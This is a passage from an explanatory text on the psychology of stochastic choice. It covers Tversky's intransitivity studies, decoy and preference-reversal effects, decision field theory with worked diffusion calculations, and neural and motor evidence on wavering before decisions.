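| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbours and choose the bigger prize, taking a over b, b over c, and so on. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected these people to take e over a, completing a cycle.

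Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each of them chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had designed it, but when asked whether it could lead to cycles, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

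Regenwetter and colleagues object to the test. Jim's adviser would fail it, even though she has a perfectly good ranking every day. They argue that researchers should instead check whether the data break the triangle inequality. For the first student, a beat c 70% of the time and c beat e 60% of the time, so a should have beaten e at least 30% of the time. It did so only 15% of the time, which violates the inequality. But each of these figures comes from 20 choices, and a mixture of rankings could easily have produced the student's data as a whole by chance (p = 0.34). Data from six of Tversky's eight students fell outside the model, but only one student's did so significantly.

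They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, with 20 choices per pair. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 23 satisfied every triangle inequality exactly. Two of the 54, both from the same student, violated the model significantly, but a 5% test would produce two or three false alarms by chance. The test had reasonable power, rejecting the model in about 77% of simulated cases where it was false.

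Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected to the assumption that a person draws a fresh ranking at each choice. A related weakness is that the triangle test can miss intransitive preferences. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x half the time, and has the reverse cycle the other half, is never transitive, but chooses 50–50 in every pair and so passes the test. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they think their model is simpler.

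The later evidence seems mixed. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts didn't replicate Tversky's pattern, while Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many people violating weak transitivity in the predictable way. These findings are partly about different things, since a mixture of rankings can violate weak transitivity even if the person never has cyclic preferences. Still, a mixture only allows Tversky's pattern, whereas his rule predicted its direction in advance, and I don't see how the choice frequencies alone could decide between the two explanations. For people whose majority choices really do form cycles, Thurstone's normal model and Luce's rule are both wrong, but the general random utility model is not ruled out.

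### The same question three times in a row

If choices vary because tastes or moods vary, the variation should mostly disappear when the same question comes up three times within a minute. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by having 80 students in Los Angeles choose between lotteries in ten pairs. Four pairs were hard, meaning neither lottery was clearly better. In one hard pair, the first lottery paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal chances, and the second paid 19, 32, 38 or 86, which has the same average (20 tokens were worth a dollar). In the first part of the experiment, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced. In a later part, each of seven questions came three times in a row, and the students knew it. Only one randomly drawn round from these parts counted for payment, so students could not spread their risk by combining payoffs from several rounds.

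When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the switching was on the hard pairs. The median time for the second and third answers in a row was 2 seconds, about what it takes to move the mouse, so the students were hardly reconsidering the question. Two assistants classified the students' written explanations. Among the students who switched in a row and whose explanations both assistants classified the same way, 79% said they had switched deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify.

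At one point students could also pay a token to let a simulated coin choose between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility, whatever utilities are drawn, because the coin yields the average of the two lotteries' expected utilities minus the cost, which is always less than the expected utility of the better lottery.

A person may want to randomise between the two bets if they don't trust the probability of 0.6 and judge each plan by its expected utility in the worse state. A alone has a utility of −200 in its worse state, and B alone has −500. Taking A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7 has an expected utility of 0 in both states, so this person prefers it to either bet. An observer would see them take A 71% of the time, compared with 69% for the person with the wandering weight, and would need a great many choices to tell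 the two apart.

Agranov and Ortoleva note that their result counts against random utility only if the utility function drawn stays the same while a question is repeated. A model that draws a new utility function for every question, even consecutive identical ones, would be consistent with the result. I think such draws would change too quickly to be moods.

*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) challenges Agranov and Ortoleva's evidence that utility differences explain little of the switching once one controls for whether a pair was hard. The hard pairs in that evidence had very small utility differences and the easy pairs had large ones, with none in between, so the label "hard" already captured the effect of utility differences. In a new experiment with many intermediate pairs, people switched more often the closer they were to indifference, as models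 with a fixed utility difference plus noise predict. People also took a free coin toss more often near indifference, but the mixtures they chose explicitly did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. When the toss cost something, people took it 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 participants never did. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* likewise attributes most mixing to stochastic choice and only a small part to a taste for mixtures.

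Random utility explains varying choices well when the repetitions are far apart, which is the ordinary case of a person who answers differently on different days. Some people also randomise on purpose when they can see that a question is being repeated. They are choosing a mixture of the options, which the standard model leaves out.

### A decoy, and a price tag

Every model in the table requires regularity, so a violation of it is evidence against all of them. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported one in 1982. They gave about 150 students choices in six categories, including beers, cars and restaurants, where one option was better on one attribute and its rival was better on another. Then they added a decoy that was no better than the first option on either attribute and worse on at least one, but not worse than the rival on both. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but adding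 it tended to increase the first option's share. The cruise example from Bhatia's research has the same structure.

Suppose 100 people split evenly between two restaurants. When a third is added as a decoy, two people choose it and 58 choose the first restaurant. Random utility can't explain this increase, because anyone who picks the first restaurant from three options would also have picked it from two, so its count can't rise above 50. This holds for any noise distribution, whether normal, Gumbel or correlated.

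Busemeyer and Diederich call such violations systematic and robust, and conclude that they rule out standard random utility models. But Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the decoy effect appeared mainly when the attributes were given as numbers, and tended to disappear when people saw pictures or tasted the product. Even so, a model of choice should also cover people reading numbers. A random utility model can fit the effect if the decoy is allowed to change the distribution of the other options' utilities, but without a theory of how decoys do this, the model no longer rules anything out. Decision field theory is one such theory, and attributes the decoy's influence to competition between similar options as preference builds up.

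Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found another kind of failure in 1971. They paired bets of nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In their first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

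Noise alone would produce some reversals, because the utilities when a person prices the bets may differ from those when they choose between them. But it should produce as many in one direction as in the other. Let p be the chance that the safer bet has the higher utility. The person then chooses the safer bet with probability p and prices it higher with probability p. Some of the time they do both. Excluding those cases, the chance of choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher equals the chance of choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, so the two reversals must be equally common. In fact, 144 of the 173 students never made the second kind.

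This rules out any model in which the same distribution of utilities determines both choices and prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little, which inflates the price of the $16 bet, and that they don't do this when choosing. Random utility could still describe both the choices and the prices if each had its own distribution, but that would require two utility functions instead of the one the theory was supposed to need.

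### Seconds

These models all predict how often a person chooses each option, but not how long the choice takes. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the median student took 10 seconds to choose from a hard pair the first time they saw it and 4 seconds to choose from an easy one. In the line-length experiment, people who picked the worse line tended to take longer. A static random utility model draws the utilities once and compares them once, and nothing in it makes the comparison slower when the drawn utilities are close.

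The random utility model cannot relate what a person chooses after two seconds to what they choose after a minute. Busemeyer and Diederich make this criticism of static models generally. One could fit a mean weight of 0.6 to the quick choices and a different mean to the slow ones, but could not predict the second mean from the first. And if a person reaches for A, draws back, reaches for B and finally settles on A, the data include only the final choice of A.

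## How can a preference build up during deliberation?

In a random utility model, a person's utilities are drawn at random once per choice, while in decision field theory, they are drawn repeatedly as the person deliberates. Each draw moves their preference slightly towards one option, and they choose once it has moved far enough. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) uses this idea to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

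### Seven steps from expected utility

Busemeyer and Townsend started from expected utility and changed it one step at a time. Panchal's lecture slides *Decision Field Theory* go through the steps using the two bets from earlier. Bet A wins 200 in state 1 and loses 200 in state 2, and bet B loses 500 in state 1 and wins 500 in state 2.

1. In plain expected utility, a weight of 0.6 on state 1 makes A worth 40 and B worth −100. The only parameter is the mean difference, d = 140. Because it is positive, the person always takes A.
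2. Attention now varies between occasions, so the difference between the bets has a variance, σ². If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, σ is 280 and the person takes A 69% of the time. This is the random utility model again.
3. Attention also varies within a single choice. The person draws a weight, adds the resulting difference to a running total, and draws again. They take A when the total reaches a threshold θ, and B when it reaches −θ.
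4. The total can start at some point z other than zero, for example because the person already knows one of two brands.
5. The total can fade or grow by itself. Each new total is (1 − s) times the old one plus the latest difference. If s is between 0 and 1, early impressions fade and late ones count for more. If s is negative, early ones count for more.
6. Consequences loom larger as the person gets closer to choosing, at a rate that depends on a goal gradient, c. The gradient is usually steeper for losses than for gains.
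7. A time unit, h, turns samples into seconds. It is the time the person spends on one pair of consequences before attention moves to another.

Suppose the threshold is 560, the total starts at zero, and the first three weights are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. The difference between the bets is 1400w − 700, so the samples are −140, 420 and 280. The total goes from −140 to 280 to 560, so the person first leans towards B and then takes A. If a tenth of the total fades at each step, it goes from −140 to 294 to about 545, which is below the threshold, so the person has to keep thinking.

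The sixth step explains why people are slow to choose between two bad options. As a person moves towards one option, its drawbacks weigh more heavily and push them back towards the other, where the same thing happens. With two good options, getting closer to one makes it more attractive. The theory therefore predicts longer deliberation between two bad options than between two good ones, even if the mean difference between the options is the same.

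### The update rule

Busemeyer and Diederich write the model for any number of options:

P(t + h) = S P(t) + V(t + h)

P(t) lists the strength of preference for each option at time t. V(t + h) lists the *valences*, which measure how much better or worse each option looks than the others at that moment.

Three components determine the valences. A table M gives the value of every option in every state, or on every attribute, and a list W(t) gives the attention each state or attribute is getting at time t. Multiplying M by W(t) gives each option's apparent value at that moment, which for the bets is 400w − 200 for A and 500 − 1000w for B. A contrast matrix C then subtracts the average of the other options' values from each option's value, so A's valence is 1400w − 700 and B's is 700 − 1400w. The attention weights fluctuate during deliberation, but their averages and variances stay the same.

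The feedback matrix S determines how existing preferences affect preferences at the next moment. Its diagonal entries set how much of each preference carries over. The other entries, usually zero or negative, set how strongly the options suppress one another.

If two options start from opposite preferences, such as 0 and 0, their preferences stay opposite, so one number can track both. The s in the fifth step then equals the leakage minus the suppression. If A keeps 90% of its preference at each step, and B's preference acts on A with a weight of −0.1, the two effects cancel and the total behaves as if nothing faded. Choices between two options therefore can't separate leakage from suppression, although the difference matters a great deal with three options.

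### The two bets as a diffusion

A simple diffusion model is the special case where s is zero, the goal gradient is flat, and evidence arrives in a continuous stream. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, worked out general formulas for choice probabilities and times. For a simple diffusion from a neutral start they reduce to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2dθ/σ²))

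E(N) = (θ/d) × (2P(A) − 1)

where E(N) is the mean number of samples before the choice.

The formula for time comes from calculating the average final total in two ways. Each sample adds d on average, so the final total averages d × E(N). The total ends at θ with probability P(A) and at −θ otherwise, so it also averages θ × (2P(A) − 1). Setting these two averages equal gives E(N).

To get the choice probability, let x be the running total and consider e^(−2dx/σ²). The drift tends to shrink this quantity, the noise tends to increase it, and the factor 2d/σ² is exactly the one at which the two effects cancel, so its average never changes. It starts at 1. With k = 2dθ/σ², it ends at e^(−k) if A wins and at e^k if B wins. So

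1 = P(A) e^(−k) + (1 − P(A)) e^k

and solving for P(A) gives the formula above. It is the logistic rule from the previous section, with the utility difference multiplied by 2θ/σ². Luce's choice shares therefore don't require Gumbel noise, because a running total with two thresholds produces them too.

For the two bets, the evidence per sample has mean 140 and standard deviation 280. With a threshold of 560, k is 2, so the person chooses A 88% of the time and takes about 3.0 samples on average to decide. Doubling the threshold to 1,120 means the person chooses A 98% of the time and takes about 7.7 samples on average. The table also shows results for two other weights on state 1.

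| Mean weight on state 1 | Drift per sample | Threshold 560 | Threshold 1,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 14 | A 55% of the time, 4.0 samples | A 60% of the time, 15.8 samples |
| 0.6 | 140 | A 88%, 3.0 samples | A 98%, 7.7 samples |
| 0.8 | 420 | A 99.8%, 1.3 samples | A almost always, 2.7 samples |

These figures come from the continuous approximation. Someone who takes whole samples usually overshoots the threshold, which acts like a slightly higher threshold and makes them slower and more accurate. The approximation error is easiest to see if attention is all-or-nothing, so that each sample is either +700 or −700. With a threshold of 560, the person always decides after exactly one sample and chooses A 60% of the time. The continuous formulas give 0.7 samples and 58%.

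The rows of the table show that close choices take longer than easy ones, which expected utility couldn't explain. The columns show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Busemeyer and Diederich suggest that people set a high threshold for important decisions and a low one when they are in a hurry or don't much care.

The model also predicts choices at a fixed deadline, when the person takes whichever option is ahead. If no evidence fades, A's lead after n samples has mean 140n and standard deviation 280√n. A is ahead 69% of the time after one sample, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. The 69% is the random utility model's prediction, and the later figures follow from it without new parameters. If old evidence fades, A's share levels off with more time. In the continuous version, with a decay rate of 0.5 per sample, it never rises above 84%.

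Because σ belongs to a pair of options rather than to either one, the model also allows choices that a fixed value per option would rule out. Panchal illustrates this with two even bets, one to win or lose 5 and the other to win or lose 50, both worth 0 on average. Suppose the threshold is 25 and the alternative is a sure loss of 1. The drift towards either bet is then 1, but the standard deviation is 5 for the small bet and 50 for the large one. By the formula, the person takes the small bet 88% of the time and the large bet 50.5% of the time. If the alternative is a sure gain of 1, those figures become 12% and 49.5%. The small bet therefore looks better than the large one against the sure loss and worse against the sure gain, although the bets' payoffs and utilities are the same in both cases.

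### Preferences that flip under time pressure

In the cases described so far, a person who starts with no preference picks the option with the higher mean value more than half the time, however much they hurry. But according to Busemeyer and Diederich, experiments have found that people can choose A more often than B when time is short, and B more often when they have longer.

A biased starting point can produce this. Suppose the person starts at −420, on the side of B. With a threshold of 560, they are already close to taking B, and they take A only 40% of the time. Raising the threshold to 1,120 gives the evidence more time to overcome the bias, and they take A 92% of the time. A biased start is plausible when the person is choosing between a familiar brand and a new one, but in many choices they have no history with either option.

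Adele Diederich's version of the model explains the flip through attention instead. A person considers one attribute at a time, beginning with the most important, and at each moment has a fixed chance of switching to another. Suppose someone compares two flats, one slightly cheaper and the other with much better light. If we ignore noise, suppose each moment spent on rent adds 1 in favour of the cheaper flat, and each moment spent on light adds 3 in favour of the brighter one. The person thinks about rent for four moments and then switches to light.

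With a threshold of 3, the person takes the cheap flat after three moments, before thinking about light. With a threshold of 6, the total rises to 4, then falls to 1, −2, −5 and −8, and the person takes the bright flat at the eighth moment. How much they value each attribute is the same in both cases. Busemeyer and Diederich note that such reversals tend to occur when, as here, the most important attribute weakly favours one option and a less important attribute strongly favours the other. Diederich later tested the model on choices that people made under several levels of time pressure.

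With a biased start, the person leans toward one option before reading anything about them. In Diederich's account, the early lean depends on what the person reads first, so having people read about light first should reverse the hurried choices. Under either explanation, a utility function fitted only to hurried choices would predict the unhurried ones badly.

### Why unpopular choices take longer

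People usually take longer to choose an option they rarely choose. If someone picks coffee over tea 80% of the time, they tend to decide more slowly when they pick tea. Busemeyer and Diederich call this an important empirical law and cite 1978 work by William Petrusic and Donald Jamieson.

The simple diffusion model gets this wrong because, with a neutral start and a constant drift, it predicts the same mean decision time whichever option is chosen. In the two-bet example with a threshold of 560, the person chooses A much more often than B, but choosing either bet takes 3.0 samples on average.

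Shifting attention solves the problem by making choices of the less popular option slower. Usually, attention to the important attribute quickly moves the preference to the threshold for the popular option. Sometimes the preference has not reached a threshold when attention shifts to the other attribute, which can then move it toward the less popular option. The difference in time disappears if attention never shifts, or if it shifts so fast that the attributes blend into one.

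Roger Ratcliff's 1978 diffusion model of memory let the drift vary between occasions, which has a similar effect. Suppose the mean weight on state 1 is 0.51 on half of all occasions and 0.6 on the rest, and the threshold is 1,120. Most choices of B come from the 0.51 occasions, when choices are slower. By the table's figures, choices of A take 10.8 samples on average and choices of B take 15.4. This explanation needs no shift between attributes, so the slowness of unpopular choices is not enough to show that attention shifted.

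### How a decoy helps its neighbour

No standard random utility model could explain the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that hardly anyone chooses makes more people choose the option it resembles. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, explained it by proposing that similar options suppress each other.

In one example, a buyer chooses between cars. Car A scores 3 on quality and 1 on economy, and car B scores 1 on quality and 3 on economy. The decoy, car D, scores 2.5 on quality and 0.5 on economy, slightly worse than A on both. Preferences for similar cars suppress each other strongly, while preferences for dissimilar cars barely do. The feedback matrix therefore has a link of −0.025 between A and D, which are similar, and −0.001 between B and D, which are not.

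The preference for D soon turns negative because D compares badly with A and B. Since the links between options are also negative, a negative preference for D raises the preferences for A and B. If the preference for D is −10, the preference for A gains 0.25 at each step and the preference for B gains 0.01. Roe and colleagues calculated that adding D raises A's share from 50% to 69% when A and B start out equally popular, and from 45% to 65% when A starts out behind. Adding D has no effect if the negative links are removed.

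Without being refitted, the model also produces the *similarity effect*, which works in the opposite direction. When the new car resembles A but is a real competitor rather than a worse version, it and A both do well while attention is on quality and badly while it is on economy, so they split the choices of people who happen to think mostly about quality. In one calculation, A beats B 55% to 45% when they are the only two cars, but when the competitor is added, B gets 40% and A gets 30%.

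In the model, suppression weakens with distance, so a decoy should help A less the further it is from A. Moving the decoy's quality score down from 3 to 0.5, and weakening the link to match, reduces A's predicted share from 65% to 55%, the same as without a decoy. Roe and colleagues cite experiments where the effect shrank and finally vanished in this way. The boost also takes time to build up, so decoys should have less influence on people in a hurry. Jonathan Pettibone tested this in 2012 with four levels of time pressure and found larger decoy effects when people had more time.

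In this model, thinking for longer strengthens the decoy effect. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the effect is a careless mistake that more thought would correct.

### One set of utilities for choices and prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals in which people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Busemeyer and Diederich model these reversals with a single utility scale by treating pricing as a search, although the reversals had seemed to require one utility function for choosing and another for pricing.

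The person thinks of a price and compares it with the bet, using the same diffusion process as in any choice. If they choose the bet, they raise the price by a fixed amount and compare again, and if they choose the price, they lower it. Each time the preference passes through zero, there is a small chance that they judge the two equal and report that price. The search adds two parameters, the size of the price step and the chance of stopping at zero.

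To see how this could reverse a preference, suppose the search starts halfway between a bet's best and worst outcomes. For a bet with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, the search starts at $7, but the bet is worth only $3.94 on average. Because the outcomes are far apart, comparisons are noisy and the preference often passes through zero. The search may well stop before the price has fallen to $3.94. The safer bet, worth $3.95 on average, starts at $1.50, but its outcome is almost certain, so comparisons are more precise and its price can climb close to $3.95.

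This explanation resembles Lichtenstein and Slovic's own account of the reversals. The search model also predicts the whole spread of prices a person would give on different occasions, which a theory with fixed utilities doesn't. But the explanation depends on where the search begins, and the utilities don't determine that.

### Watching attention move

In decision field theory, preferences change during deliberation mainly because attention shifts, but the early tests inferred attention from choices. Eye tracking let researchers observe part of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* links decision field theory to later models that include eye movements, the best known by Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel.

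In their 2010 experiment, 39 students rated snack foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them while a camera followed their eyes. In the model, preference moves towards whichever food the person is looking at, and the other food's rating counts for only 0.3 of its full value. In each millisecond, the average movement towards the food in view is

0.0002 × (its rating − 0.3 × the other food's rating)

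with noise of standard deviation 0.02 and thresholds at 1 and −1. Krajbich and his co-workers fitted the model to half of the trials. It then reproduced the main patterns in the other half, including how choices and decision times depended on the difference in ratings, and people's tendency to choose the food they had looked at for longer.

For example, a person might be choosing between two foods they rated 5 and 3. While they look at the better food, their preference moves towards it by 0.00082 per millisecond. While they look at the worse one, their preference moves towards that one by 0.0003 per millisecond. If their gaze switches quickly and divides its time equally, the diffusion formulas predict that they will choose the better food about 79% of the time, after about 2.2 seconds. Spending 70% of the time looking at the better food raises this to 92%. Spending only 30% lowers it to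 54%, so someone who happens to look mostly at the worse food is almost as likely to choose it as the better one.

These calculations treat gaze as a cause, but people may also look longer at a food because they are already leaning towards it, which would produce some of the same correlation. In an earlier experiment, Armel, Aurelie Beaumel and Rangel controlled how long each item stayed in view. People were somewhat more likely to choose a food they liked if it stayed on the screen longer. Gaze therefore does seem to have some influence on choice, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the correlation between looking and choosing is due to that influence.

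### Rival accumulators

Race models also let evidence add up over time (Heathcote and Matzke, 2022). Each possible response has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. The totals needn't inhibit one another, and the model needn't compare the options directly.

Busemeyer and Diederich object that the simplest race models predict faster decisions when there are more options. If a new option doesn't change the other options' times, the fastest of three can't be slower than the fastest of two. But people generally take longer with more options (the evidence is mixed). In Busemeyer and Diederich's worked example of decision field theory, the mean time rises from 5.9 units with two options to 6.4 with three. The objection doesn't apply to race models that let a new option change the speed of the others, as newer models of decoy effects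 do.

In the *leaky competing accumulator*, by Marius Usher and James McClelland, each option's total leaks and the totals suppress one another, much as in decision field theory. But no total can fall below zero, just as neurons can't fire at a negative rate. The model therefore can't use Roe and colleagues' explanation of the decoy, which needs a negative preference to pass through a negative link. Usher and McClelland relied instead on loss aversion, which means that disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size when options are compared. Konstantinos Tsetsos, Usher and Nick Chater simulated both models in 2010 and concluded that the leaky accumulator gave the more robust account of decoy effects.

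These models are hard to tell apart using only choices between two options. Bogacz (2006) analysed six models of two-option choice and showed that all but one reduce to the simple diffusion model for suitable parameter values. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) also note that the leaky accumulator can approximate the computations of decision field theory. Evans, Holmes and Trueblood (2019) compared four models of decoy effects and found that earlier comparisons based mainly on choices had been largely inconclusive, and that decision times constrained the models much more. A good fit to two-option choices is therefore evidence for accumulation in general, but only weak evidence for the version in decision field theory.

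Recordings from the brain also support the general idea. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* reports that in experiments on judging the direction of moving dots, activity in neurons that control eye movements rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and reached about the same level just before each decision. The experimenters could measure the evidence the dots supplied, but the evidence for choosing between Rome and a beach has to come from the person's own memories and expectations, which nobody can measure in the same way.

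### What the model cannot do

The payoffs stay fixed, as Sotala noticed. In *John Homer Promotion Portfolio*, Homer describes a version of decision field theory that adds learning, so it also covers people who discover payoffs by experience rather than from a description. This still doesn't address van Gelder's first complaint, which was about motivation, because learning what an option yields is different from coming to want something else.

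The usual version also can't produce a majority cycle. If the drift favours x over y and y over z, the two differences add up to a drift that favours x over z, so a person who starts out neutral will pick x over z more than half the time. This doesn't fit the first student in Tversky's experiment, whose majority choices formed a cycle. Busemeyer and Diederich acknowledge that people have occasionally reported such cycles and that the theory can't accommodate them. A mixture of rankings can accommodate them, so in this respect decision field theory is more restrictive than the most general random utility model.

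The model also has many parameters. In 1992, Busemeyer and Townsend counted the parameters they would have to estimate if every pair of options had its own drift, noise, decay and starting point. With two options, they would need 8 parameters to explain 9 data points. With five, they would need 44 parameters to explain 60 data points (choice shares, mean times, and the means and variances of prices). Deriving the drifts from one table of payoffs and attention weights gives the model much less freedom to fit the data. Busemeyer and Diederich recommend estimating the parameters from one kind of data, such as choices between two options, and then using the same parameters to predict another kind, such as prices or choices under time pressure.

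### Is it still a utility theory?

Decision field theory includes older theories as special cases. Roe and colleagues show that if attention stops fluctuating and the person keeps no memory of earlier moments, the theory ranks the options in the same order as a standard weighted utility model. If memory is perfect, the options don't suppress one another and the deadline is fixed, the theory becomes a Thurstone model. In the 1992 paper, it becomes expected utility theory when the noise shrinks to zero and preference moves instantly to its final value.

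A theory built on utilities can therefore include deliberation, and van Gelder was wrong if he meant otherwise. Decision field theory has utilities in its table of payoffs, and they set the drift. It drops the assumption that a person identifies the option with the higher expected utility and chooses it. His complaint does apply to theories that specify only utilities, because a utility function doesn't specify a threshold, a starting point or the order in which a person thinks about things.

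In expected utility, the weight of 0.6 is how likely the person thinks state 1 is, whereas in decision field theory it is how much attention state 1 gets, which can differ from how likely they think it is. Roe and colleagues contrast consumer magazines, which list every attribute of a car side by side, with advertisements, which draw attention to the attributes that favour the sponsor's product. An advertisement that kept a person's attention on state 2 could move the average weight on state 1 from 0.6 to 0.4, and the drift from 140 to −140, without changing what they believe about the odds or how much they would enjoy winning 500. They would then choose B 88% of the time. Someone who inferred the person's utilities and beliefs from those choices would get at least one of them wrong.

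## Why do people waver before deciding?

In decision field theory, wavering comes from noise. A person's attention wanders, so the running total of their preference wanders too, and it may move towards one option before it ends at the other. Philosophers who study rational choice have another explanation. Leaning towards an option can be evidence about how good it is, and then the expected utilities change while the person is comparing them. For example, a driver who plans to take the quieter of two roads may suspect that everyone else has the same plan. The other road then looks better, but the driver may go on to suspect that everyone else will switch too, which makes the first road look better again.

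### How much wavering noise would produce

Suppose the person faces the same two bets, with a mean weight of 0.6 on state 1 and thresholds at 560 for A and −560 for B. We count the person as having leaned towards B if the total ever reached −280, halfway to the threshold for B.

Starting from zero, the total has a probability of 0.335 of reaching −280, halfway to B, before it reaches 560. From −280, it still has a probability of 0.644 of reaching 560 before −560, because the evidence favours A on average. Both figures come from the averaging argument used for the choice probabilities, with different starting points and thresholds. The probability that the total falls to −280 and the person then chooses A is the product of the two, 0.216. The person chooses A in 88.1% of all deliberations, so about a quarter of the deliberations that end in A were halfway to B at some point.

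The share of people who get halfway to the option they turn down depends on how close the choice is. It is 5% when the mean weight is 0.8, 33% when it is 0.51, and only a third in an exact tie, so even then most people would never get that far. The model also implies that choices of B involve as much wavering as choices of A. People rarely choose B, but when they do, they have been halfway to A about a quarter of the time.

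The final bet alone isn't enough to check these figures, so researchers have looked for signs of the running total in neural activity and in the path of a moving hand.

### Decoding a monkey's plan

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, recorded neural activity in two monkeys as they chose between two targets on a screen. The monkeys had to reach a target without hitting any of four barriers. In forced choices a barrier blocked one of the targets, and in free choices both were open. Both targets earned the same reward. After the targets appeared, the monkeys had to wait up to a second for a signal before moving.

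Each monkey had 96 electrodes in each of two brain areas that prepare and produce arm movements. Kaufman and colleagues used the forced choices to build a decoder, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity that indicated whether the monkey was planning to reach left or right. The decoder was correct shortly before the movement on 99% of forced choices for one monkey and 94% for the other.

They then applied the decoder to free choices and looked for reversals. They counted a choice as wavering if the decoded plan was strongly left at one moment and strongly right at another. "Strongly left" meant that the signal was at least ten times as likely to come from a forced choice of the left target as from a forced choice of the right one. By this standard, the monkeys wavered on 13% of free choices and 2% of forced ones. The rate for free choices ranged from 3% to 24% across seven sets of recordings.

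To check that the swings were real, the experimenters sometimes opened a blocked target while the monkey was waiting. When the monkey then went to the newly opened target, presumably because it had changed its plan, the decoder showed a large swing 40% of the time, compared with 5% when the monkey kept to the original target. The decoder therefore missed many changes of plan, probably because they came too late, but it seldom showed a change when one was unlikely.

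The 13% can't be compared directly with the quarter calculated for the two bets, because they are based on different standards for a reversal. Kaufman and colleagues also left out several days of recordings, including days when a monkey's preferences were unstable, so their figure may not be typical even of these two animals.

The timing of the plans doesn't quite fit a slow climb to a threshold. The monkeys usually formed a first plan about as quickly in free choices as in forced ones, within roughly a fifth of a second, and sometimes revised it while they waited. A model for these monkeys would have to let the total keep changing until the signal came, as the fixed-deadline version does.

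Slow reactions did not always involve wavering. When a blocked target opened late and the monkey ignored it, its reaction was sometimes slow even though the decoded plan never changed. Kaufman and colleagues call this hesitation. In one set of recordings, they found that free choices without an enforced wait took a median of 56 milliseconds longer than forced ones, and that the slow free choices tended to be those where the early plan had pointed to the wrong target. *Spiking attractor model of motor cortex* suggests that this could happen because groups of neurons compete during preparation. In the model, the response is slower if the wrong group happens to be active when the monkey learns which target to reach for. A long decision time is therefore only a rough guide to how much an animal or a person has wavered.

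These monkeys had little to deliberate about, because the rewards were equal and the targets differed mainly in how hard they were to reach. Kaufman and colleagues also point out that the motor areas may only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, studied preference more directly by recording from monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in valuing options. While a monkey made a single choice, activity there alternated between states associated with one option's value and states associated with the other's. The pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or vacillate.

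This looks very like the shifting attention in decision field theory. But people can think about an option without leaning towards it. Someone choosing between coffee and tea might think about each in turn while their overall preference for coffee grows steadily, because every thought of tea reminds them how little they want it. The orbitofrontal recordings are better evidence that animals consider the options alternately than that their overall preference keeps reversing.

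### Changing course in mid-reach

Researchers can also measure changes of mind in people, though more crudely, by tracking hand movements. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, asked three people to judge whether a cloud of flickering dots was moving mainly left or right. They answered by pushing a handle to a target on the side they chose, and each did 1,500 test trials. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position.

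On some trials, the person started moving their hand towards one target, then changed direction and went to the other. They had seen nothing new since starting to move, yet most of these changes corrected a mistake, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the beginning.

Resulaj and colleagues explain this by the time the brain needs to process what it sees and start a movement, which they put at 300 to 400 milliseconds. The last dots a person sees therefore arrive too late to affect the first decision. In their model, the running total keeps moving after it reaches a threshold, as this late evidence comes in. If the total moves back far enough before a deadline, the person reverses the decision. For all three people, the best-fitting point of reversal was between zero and the opposite threshold. In the example of the two bets, someone who had set off towards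 B at −560 would turn back once the total had risen to some level between 0 and 560.

The random fluctuations in the dots' motion on each trial support this. Fluctuations early in the trial tended to favour the person's first choice, and on trials with a change of mind, those just before the hand moved tended to favour the second. When Resulaj and colleagues told two of the people to take longer, their first decisions became more accurate and they changed their minds less often.

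In a similar experiment with four people, *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* found that changes of mind were most common when the motion was weak and again tended to improve accuracy. Noise would produce this pattern, since weak evidence leaves more early mistakes to correct.

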